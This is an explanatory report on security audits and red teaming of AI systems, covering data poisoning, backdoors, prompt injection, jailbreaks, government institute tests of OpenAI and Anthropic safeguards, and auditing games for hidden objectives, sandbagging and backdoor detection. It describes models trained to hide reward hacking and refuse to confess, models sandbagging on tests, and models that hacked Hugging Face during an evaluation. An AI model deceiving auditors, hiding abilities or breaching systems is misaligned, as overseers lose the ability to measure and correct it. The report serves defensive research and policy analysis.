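# Security audits and red teaming of AI systems as legal requirements, and the dependence on outside training data

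## What can be attacked in an AI system, and how audits and red teams examine it

In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail. A security audit is a structured check of a system and its developer's practices against stated claims, rules or standards, and it ends in a written conclusion. Red teaming came to AI from the military and network security, and auditing came from finance and industrial safety. AI developers at first used both by choice, but governments have since begun to require them. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, another name for red teaming.

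Regulators had a practical reason to choose red teaming. Around 2024, Andrew Eichen of the firm Luminos.Law wrote for the privacy association IAPP that agencies can grade older systems, which make predictions, with numerical tests. A generative model writes something new each time, and a small change in the request can change the answer, so a fixed test covers very little. A regulator can instead list the outcomes it fears most and have independent testers try to cause them.

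### One model, from data collection to release

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its developer first gathers training text, often from web pages, code repositories and public datasets, as Chen, Zhou and colleagues describe in *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2026). Pretraining then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit that text. A shorter round of training on example answers and human ratings turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. At release, the developer either publishes the weights for anyone to download or keeps them private and offers access to the model over the internet.

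Attackers can target an AI system before it is trained by placing material in the training data that makes the trained model misbehave. This is called data poisoning, and it is hard to prevent because there is too much text for people to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. Some public datasets are also just lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pages, so anyone who buys a listed domain can control what later users download from it. Attackers can use poisoning to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Poisoning a fairly small share of the data can be enough. Later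 rounds of training are open to the same attack because developers often collect answers and ratings from large numbers of people.

Many companies download a pretrained model instead of pretraining their own, and someone may have tampered with it first. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both the new owner's further training and additional safety training, so a company cannot rely on its own adjustments to remove a backdoor from a model of unknown origin.

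A model's weights are worth stealing at any point after pretraining. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside checks on the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. It notes that a thief can run a stolen model without the public product's protections, and that at least two of these companies have already lost research-related intellectual property to theft. A slower route is model extraction, in which the attacker sends a service many queries and works out the model's internals from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who used this method to recover some internal dimensions and one layer of commercial models, which is far less than a working copy.

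Users can also attack a model after its release. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. It is universal if it works on most forbidden requests. Users can also extract private data, because models memorise some of their training text word for word. The NIST taxonomy reports that certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8 percent. Larger models are more prone to this, and an attacker who already knows part of a record is more likely to get the rest.

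Sometimes the user is the victim of an attack. Many systems let a model read web pages, emails or company files while it works, and an attacker can hide instructions in that material, which is called prompt injection. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and uses *direct* prompt injection for users who try to override a system's instructions themselves. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. Database software has had a similar flaw for decades. The risk is greater with an agent, a system in which a model can take actions such as sending mail or running code, because a hidden instruction can then cause it to send private files to a stranger. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) sorts attacks into twelve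 types and their effects into fifteen kinds. Prompt injection can cause nine of the fifteen, more than any other type.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that the success rate of prompt injection declined over time as developers trained models to resist it. An attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume some injections will get through and limit in advance what a hijacked model can access.

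### Why ordinary software tests miss much of this

An ordinary program follows its source code. If a bank's website must refuse transfers above a limit, a programmer wrote a line that compares each transfer with that limit. A tester can read the line, try a transfer just over the limit, and be fairly confident that the site will refuse any larger one. A language model has no such line for refusing to help with a weapon. The refusal is a tendency learned in training and stored in the model's weights, so a tester who sees the model refuse one wording learns only a little about whether it will refuse another. A backdoor is even harder to find by testing, because the model passes every test that lacks the trigger.

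A second difficulty is that deployed models commonly pick each token partly at random, so the same input can give different outputs. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) warns that an attack that fails in testing may succeed later in the live system, and tells testers to decide beforehand what counts as success and how many times to repeat each attempt.

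A tester who repeats an attack only a few times can miss that it sometimes works. If an attack works once in a hundred tries and the tries are independent, the probability of seeing at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is under 10 percent for ten tries and about 95 percent for three hundred. Even an attack with a 3 percent success rate would fail a hundred times in a row about one time in twenty. These figures are for a single fixed attack, whereas real attackers change theirs when it fails.

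Vassilev and colleagues write that for many machine-learning tasks, no algorithm has a theoretical guarantee of security, which makes designing defences "inherently ad hoc and fallible". Ordinary testing is still useful because a model runs alongside servers, libraries and plug-ins that have ordinary bugs.

### Four kinds of examination

People use "AI red teaming" loosely, and it helps to separate the activities by the question each one answers.

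| Activity | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What can the model do when someone tries to get the most out of it? | Scores on sets of tasks |
| Red teaming | Can an attacker make the system do what it should not? | Logs of attacks that worked and attacks that failed |
| Penetration testing | Can an intruder break into the networks, accounts and software around the model? | A demonstrated route to something valuable |
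| Security audit | Are the developer's claims true, and do its practices meet the standard? | Documents, logs, interviews and the results of other tests |

A model may score high on a biology evaluation and still withstand the red team because its safeguards block the dangerous answers it can produce. Brundage and colleagues therefore want evaluators to see versions without safeguards as well, which show the worst case if the safeguards fail. Penetration testing covers attacks that catalogues of AI attacks leave out. For example, the Japanese list of twelve attack types excludes theft of a model through a hacked network device, on the reasonable view that this is conventional cybercrime. A test plan copied from the list would not check whether an outsider can steal the weights.

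Specialists disagree about how AI red teaming relates to existing software and security testing. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports the view that hostile prompting is closer to stress-testing software than to the simulated break-ins security professionals have in mind. It adds that a narrow focus on prompts favours safety (harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defence against malicious actors). CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* treats the two as distinct tests that need different settings and expertise. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, regard AI red teaming as cyber red teaming adapted to a new domain. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, want it to be part of existing software testing.

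Much of this dispute is over terminology, which matters in a statute. If a law requires "red teaming" without defining it, a developer could comply by testing prompts for a week while the model's weights remain on a poorly secured server.

### What a security audit examines

An audit starts from a claim or a rule. Suppose a developer states that only forty employees can copy its model's weights. The auditor first agrees with the developer on scope and access, then gathers evidence by reading the policy, asking staff how they actually work, pulling the access logs, and perhaps hiring penetration testers to try to break in. The auditor then compares the evidence with the claim, gives the developer a chance to correct factual errors, and writes a report. Brundage and colleagues want that report to set out its scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, with a shortened public version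 where the full text would expose secrets.

A full audit of an AI developer's security covers at least these matters:

- Data provenance, the record of where each piece of training data came from and what was done to it. An auditor can trace samples back to their source and compare downloaded files with the digital fingerprints that the dataset's publisher issued.
- Access to the weights: who can copy them, from which machines, and whether anyone would notice.
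- Software dependencies, including libraries, plug-ins and models from other companies. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends working from a "bill of materials", an inventory of components, where one exists.
- Safeguards, and whether the version under test is the version that customers use.
- Monitoring: what the developer logs, and who responds to an alarm.
- Incident records, with the changes that followed each failure.

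An auditor can get every one of these right for one product and still mislead. Developers run many models at once, and good behavior in a public chatbot is weak evidence about an internal tool with wider permissions. A new filter threshold or an extra tool can also invalidate a finding within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and to treat it as expired when those conditions change. They grade audits by four levels of assurance, which depend largely on how much access the auditor has. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had only the same access as ordinary users.

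### A red-team exercise, step by step

The Japanese guide divides an exercise into fifteen steps, which can be condensed into seven main stages. For example, a hospital might plan to release an assistant that summarises patient files.

The team begins with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they want and what they can reach. Here the attacker might be a curious employee, or a stranger who can get a document into a patient's file. Doctors and medical lawyers join at this stage because they know which failures would do the most harm. The team then sets the scope, which under the guide must cover the whole system, since a well-tested model from an outside supplier does not make the hospital's own software safe. The team also decides whether to attack the live service, a realistic copy or the development version, and whom to call if something breaks.

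The testers' level of access determines what kind of attacker they imitate. In black-box testing, they know nothing about the system's internals, as an outsider would. In white-box testing they know the internals well, and in grey-box testing they know part of them. On the same budget, testers who know more usually find more, but the exercise is somewhat less realistic.

The attack tends to start with automated tools, which run through libraries of known attacks quickly and repeatably but cannot go beyond them. Human testers then adapt their attacks to each of the system's answers, so the outcome depends on their skill. Teams may add AI agents that write their own attacks and occasionally find routes the experts had not considered. The team logs everything because it will need to repeat the attacks that succeed.

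The severity of a flaw depends on how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do. The testers judge the technical side, and the hospital's managers judge the consequences. The testers report a grave flaw to the people responsible immediately, before the full report is finished. Repairs may begin with an emergency block, followed by a better filter the next month and a redesign later. For the retest, the team runs each logged attack several times, because chance affects whether it succeeds. The guide recommends further rounds of testing after release, for instance after a change to the model or its instructions.

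Whoever plans the attacks should be independent of the manager responsible for the system. Even then, a test that finds nothing proves little, according to the guide, because testers have limited time and attackers may have more. Testing methods also lag behind the technology, according to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, which drew on a December 2024 workshop.

Poisoned data is the hardest case for this procedure. Testers are unlikely to find the trigger unless they have a clue, such as a known example of the poisoned data or statistics about the dataset. This is a strong argument for controlling what goes into the training data.

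### Training data from outside

Third-party training data is material that the developer did not produce. The obvious source is web crawls, which are bulk copies of public pages. Developers also use public datasets that other people have assembled, including collections of program code. They license archives from publishers and pay contractors to write example answers or rate a model's output. Some developers also train on their users' conversations.

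Developers have several separate reasons to rely less on outside training data. One is tampering, which is mainly a risk with open sources, since anyone can publish a web page but few people can alter a newspaper's archive. Another is copyright, because owners may object to copying for training. A licence settles the matter with the owner who signs it, but it does not show that the text is free of tampering. Openly licensed text can even be easy to tamper with, since it includes wikis that anyone may edit. A third reason is privacy, because a page can be lawful to copy and still contain a home address that the model later repeats.

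Suppliers can also leak a developer's confidential information. Contractors may see the developer's instructions and unreleased models, and a single breach at a supplier that serves several developers can expose all of them. The supply of data can also stop if site owners block crawlers, licences lapse, or a competitor buys the contractor.

Good provenance records help with most of these problems, and Chen and colleagues list missing records among the factors that make data attacks worse. Pretraining requires too much text for developers to write it all in-house, though doing so would remove most of the dependence on outside data. At a thousand words an hour, writing 11 trillion tokens of English would take about four million people a year of full-time work.

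## Government red teams test commercial models: the American and British institutes

Two government bodies have had much deeper access to commercial models than most outside evaluators, who see only what ordinary users see. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test models and safeguards under voluntary agreements with the developers, sometimes before release. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of these tests. The institutes endorsed both accounts. NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", and the UK AI Security Institute referred readers to the companies' posts. Most of the public detail about the tests therefore comes from the companies whose products had the flaws, and they had an interest in stressing the repairs.

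### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on its user's behalf, including on websites where the user has logged in. A CAISI team of specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents used early access to learn the system's architecture, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team did this work in July 2025 and found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

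CAISI at first thought both software flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked them. It later found that it could get past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

OpenAI did not say how many attempts the 50 percent success rate was based on. Five successes in ten tries would fit a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent, though even 19 percent would be a serious flaw in a product that handles people's accounts. The exact rate matters less than the fact that the attack combined software bugs with manipulation of the model. A penetration tester who ignored the model might have reported the two bugs as harmless, and someone who tried only hostile prompts might never have found them. This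 is good evidence, at least for agents, for Sinha and colleagues' view that AI red teaming belongs with cyber red teaming.

### The misuse safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic

The British institute's work with OpenAI went on much longer, from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks against the safeguards that stop users from getting help with biological misuse, such as weapons work.

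OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. They could also read the step-by-step reasoning of the monitor models that check conversations for misuse. OpenAI switched off some protections so the testers could probe others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

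The two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies. In some cases OpenAI further trained its classifiers, the filter models that detect harmful content. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they exposed configuration mistakes that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Tests of the filters alone could easily have missed these mistakes. OpenAI did not say how long any of the flaws took to fix.

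By the end of the testing, according to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks were still possible, but finding one required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably ban real attackers before they found one. However, a ban achieves little if the attacker can easily open another account.

OpenAI also pointed out that the testers had information and tools that real attackers lack, so some of the failures they found would be much harder for an outsider to trigger. This is true, but it is not a reason to discount the findings, because the extra access partly makes up for the testers having less time than real attackers.

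Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with both institutes. Over about a year, the institutes attacked successive versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen conversations with its Claude models. Anthropic gave them prototypes before launch and versions of Claude that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. It also gave them design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores, which helped the testers refine each attack. During critical phases, the teams were in contact every day.

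The testers found weaknesses before and after release, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some individually. One jailbreak exposed a problem so general that the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that single attack. Another came from an automated system that the testers had built to improve weak attacks, and Anthropic was still working on its response when it published its account. The company gave no success rates or repair times, and it did not say which institute found which weakness. Its account is good evidence that the tests led to changes, but it doesn't show how much safer those changes made Claude.

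Anthropic also runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In its experience, the bounties produce many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding complex flaws that require deep technical knowledge.

### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which allows some comparison between models. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden requests about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

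The best-known figures come from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, about 40 times as long.

This is real progress, but the comparison covers only two systems and one category, biological misuse, which developers defend more heavily than almost anything else. The two experts' tasks also differed, because the first attack used a weakness that was already public, whereas the second required a new jailbreak. If somebody publishes that jailbreak, attackers can again succeed in minutes until the developer blocks it. Whether an attack takes hours therefore depends a great deal on how quickly a developer fixes known weaknesses.

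Protection was also uneven. Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, said that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Anyone who has the weights can disable the filters around a model, and the developer cannot patch a copy it does not host. Sometimes attackers needed no jailbreak because a system answered a request it should have refused.

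More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard capability test accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

A serious group could hire an expert for a day, so seven hours may be little protection against it, but the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. It also makes the more modest argument that safeguards give defenders time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so other developers will eventually offer the same ability with weaker protection or none. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay that point.

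These results cover models released up to October 2025, so they do not describe the systems on sale in late 2026. Daws (2026) reported in October 2026, in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, that the institute had since published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts to break a safeguard and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. The team can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the safeguard's failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. This follows the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* attempts without a success.

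Even at face value, a limit of 0.3 percent means that a popular service facing a million such attempts could fail up to 3,000 times. To lower the limit to one in a million, the team would need about three million attempts without a failure.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that red teaming rarely meets. If the 1,000 attempts were ten ideas, each reworded a hundred times, they would be closer to ten independent attempts, and the upper limit would be about 26 percent.

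A bigger problem is that attackers do not choose their prompts at random. If one in every ten million possible prompts were a universal jailbreak, a random test of 1,000 prompts would miss it 99.99 percent of the time, and the team would correctly report a very low failure rate. An expert who learned from each refusal might still find such a prompt in an afternoon, and it would then work nearly every time for anyone the expert shared it with. Similarly, random probing would almost never have found CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, but the attack worked about half the time once the team had put it together.

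This is why the British figures in hours are more informative than a failure rate, since they measure how much work a skilled person who can adapt must do. The figures still depend on the testers, and another team might need two hours where the first needed seven. A test that finds no weaknesses means little unless the testers also state how long they tried, what access they had and whether they could change their attacks during the test.

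### American testing since the June 2026 executive order

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones.

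The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their cyber ability. Other laws often set the threshold by the computing power used in training. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. These partners may get a model before the public does, although press reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence.

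Unlike CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, the benchmark is a capability evaluation, and the order's provisions on frontier models do not mention red teaming. They also give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the review might nevertheless build on CAISI's existing evaluations. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

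The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

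Critics with quite different politics objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders could not learn the criteria, which companies were covered or who the trusted partners were. Smaller developers also had a commercial worry. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warnings that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

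There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to do well on published questions. That case does not extend to the rest of the framework, because publishing who must be told what, how long a review takes and how a company can challenge a decision would not reveal any test questions.

Some critics also doubt that the reviews are voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner, notes that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely in July after officials approved. Conner accepts that the action against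 Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the lack of public rules and judicial review. The sequence does not prove that OpenAI complied out of fear, but after June any developer had reason to think that refusing a request could hurt its business.

According to Forlini, the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned to the market. That testing may well have been useful, but outsiders have little means of telling because CAISI no longer publishes its findings. By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. These details come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Two former officials said in the report that the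 center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the center more money and attention.

### Short access, accidents and voluntary terms

FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*. FAR.AI also warned that the product relied heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure. The British institute had about four months with OpenAI's safeguards, while the American order allows at most 30 days. A deadline can change the findings. If CAISI's access had ended on the day it judged the two flaws unexploitable, it would have reported them as harmless.

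Tests can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breaches, according to Nolan, and OpenAI reported a separate incident at Irregular, an outside evaluator whose test environment mistakenly gave OpenAI's models internet access.

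Developers can end the arrangement, which is its weakest point. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) cited reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. It is unclear whether the American framework is the cause, since Conner lists its effect on sharing models with foreign governments as an open question. The British institute can test a model only if the developer agrees, whereas the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model under the AI Act. A tester that needs the developer's agreement also has a reason to be tactful about what it publishes.

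## Can auditors find a flaw that was planted on purpose?

An audit that finds nothing may have missed a flaw. To learn how often auditors miss flaws, researchers plant one on purpose in an exercise called an auditing game. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and a second group, which does not know what the flaw is, has a limited time to find it. Because the first group knows the flaw, it can check whether the second group found it.

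### Four teams and one hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025), from Anthropic and other groups, describes the best-known auditing game. A model trained on ratings of its answers can learn to exploit errors in the ratings instead of giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking. The researchers gave a model this aim and then trained it to hide the aim from questioners.

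Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Searching the training data was one of the methods that worked. The team that failed could access the model only through the public interface.

This result is encouraging for auditors, but it is weak evidence about the effect of access, because only one team had restricted access. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams had failed for some other reason, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was this team. The teams were also not given any harmless models built to look suspicious, so the game could not measure how often good auditors raise false alarms.

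### A game the auditors lost

Taylor, Black and colleagues added such decoys in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with FAR.AI. A model is sandbagging when it hides what it can do. This matters because developers often measure a model's dangerous abilities to decide how many safeguards it needs.

The builders made five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the builders prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

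The team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours. They could question the models, read transcripts and examine the models' internal activity, but they could not train them. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three harmless ones to be sandbagging, so random guessing would probably have done better. Their most promising tool was a probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered it.

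In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on up to sixteen worked answers. A single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, which exposed the one the auditors had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the final score was still only two out of five.

Removing sandbagging was therefore much easier than detecting it. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model is can train a copy on a few examples and test it again, without first determining whether the model is hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this as a precaution. They also warn that training may recover abilities more easily from password-locked models than from a model that hides them for its own reasons.

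The auditors' results also depended on how hard the builders tried to deceive them. In an earlier practice game, the builders made only a token effort. The auditors mostly succeeded in 40 person-hours by prompting the models and reading transcripts, although they missed one sandbagging model.

### TrojAI: telling backdoored models from clean ones

The largest test of this kind was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, that began work in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes the results. TrojAI addressed the case of a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and cannot inspect how it was trained. Research teams wrote software to estimate the probability that a model contained a backdoor, and NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen.

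The evaluators built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion weights, and their tasks included recognising images, detecting malware and answering questions.

Most of the successful detectors belonged to one of two families. One of these, weight analysis, examines the suspect model without running it. It computes statistics about the weights in each layer, such as their average, spread and extremes, and passes them to a classifier trained on models already labelled clean or backdoored. This is quick once the classifier exists, but it yields only a probability that the model is backdoored, so an auditor could not use it to show the developer what the backdoor does.

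Trigger reconstruction, which the programme called trigger inversion, works backwards from the model's behaviour to the trigger. The detector starts with ordinary inputs and calculates how small changes to them would alter the output. It then adjusts the inputs step by step, looking for one change that makes the model give the same wrong answer for many of them. If a small coloured patch makes a model misread every stop sign, the patch is probably a trigger, and the auditor can present it as evidence. The search is slow. In one round the time limit was ten minutes per model, and several existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours.

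The programme's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the best result that Reese and colleagues list for each family in seven rounds.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
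|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing with random layouts, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-attack detection, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

These are high scores for a problem that had hardly any literature when the programme started, but they fell sharply when the models changed. The 2022 object-detection round used two model designs and a single dataset, while the 2023 round used several of each. One method of weight analysis scored 0.96 in the earlier round and 0.52 in the later one, barely better than guessing. Many image-classification detectors also did badly when evaluators ran them on models from neighbouring rounds of the same task, although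 one group's detectors generalised better with each round.

Network size also made weight analysis harder. A large network has many redundant weights, so an attacker can spread a backdoor across them in changes too small to stand out.

Language models gave the most contradictory results. In the April 2024 round, several teams scored a perfect 1.00, but the hidden test set contained only twelve models. Evaluators later took the four best detectors, all of which had perfect scores on the original test, and tried them on models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The worst detector dropped to roughly the level of guessing. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who can try a trigger many times.

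The winning detector, BAIT, searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce one fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the beginning and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. Across 125 language models it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. But a backdoor that only switched off a model's refusals would have no fixed sentence to find. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

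Once a backdoor is found, there is still the question of what to do with the model. The programme's repair methods reduced the threat, but none could guarantee that a repaired model was free of backdoors.

### Automated auditors and larger sets of test models

Human auditors are slow and expensive, and a team that has learned what the planted flaw is cannot repeat the same test, whereas an AI agent can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes several auditing agents built in 2025. One held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Another wrote its own evaluations, 88 percent of which measured what they were supposed to.

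Ten behaviours are too few to show which methods work on which kinds of flaw. AuditBench has 56 test models, all made from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them not to confess. One method taught evasive answers, and a tougher one also penalised confessions.

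The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model sixteen times with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58 percent of the time with the best additional tool. That tool has a second AI model write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text outside the usual chat format.

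The way the researchers planted the flaw affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool, so testing a tool only on the easiest models would have badly overrated it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group, which had trained on documents and received milder training against confession. On the hardest group, which had trained on conversations and received tougher training against confession, it succeeded in 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

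Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group, but made the agent slightly worse on the models with the tougher training. One tool, meant to make models more honest, cut overall success to 22.3 percent. With it, models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports.

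The agent itself caused some of the failures. In two-thirds of the attempts where it could have used plain-text continuation without help from a second model, it never did. It also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. For example, summaries of earlier tests directly described one model becoming more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for flattery. A stronger auditor would probably use the same tools better, and the models available in late 2026 are far more capable than Haiku 4.5. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what automated auditors can do now, though the gap between easy and hard targets is a useful warning.

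### From planted flaws to real ones

In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand whether the model has a flaw, and the reliability of an alarm depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of backdoored models and 10 percent of clean ones. In a test like TrojAI, where about half the models have backdoors, nine alarms in ten are correct. If only one model in a hundred on the market had a backdoor, then among 10,000 models the detector would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 990, so only one alarm in twelve would be correct. The detector could still help auditors choose which models to examine more closely, but a regulator could not fairly ban a model because of an alarm alone.

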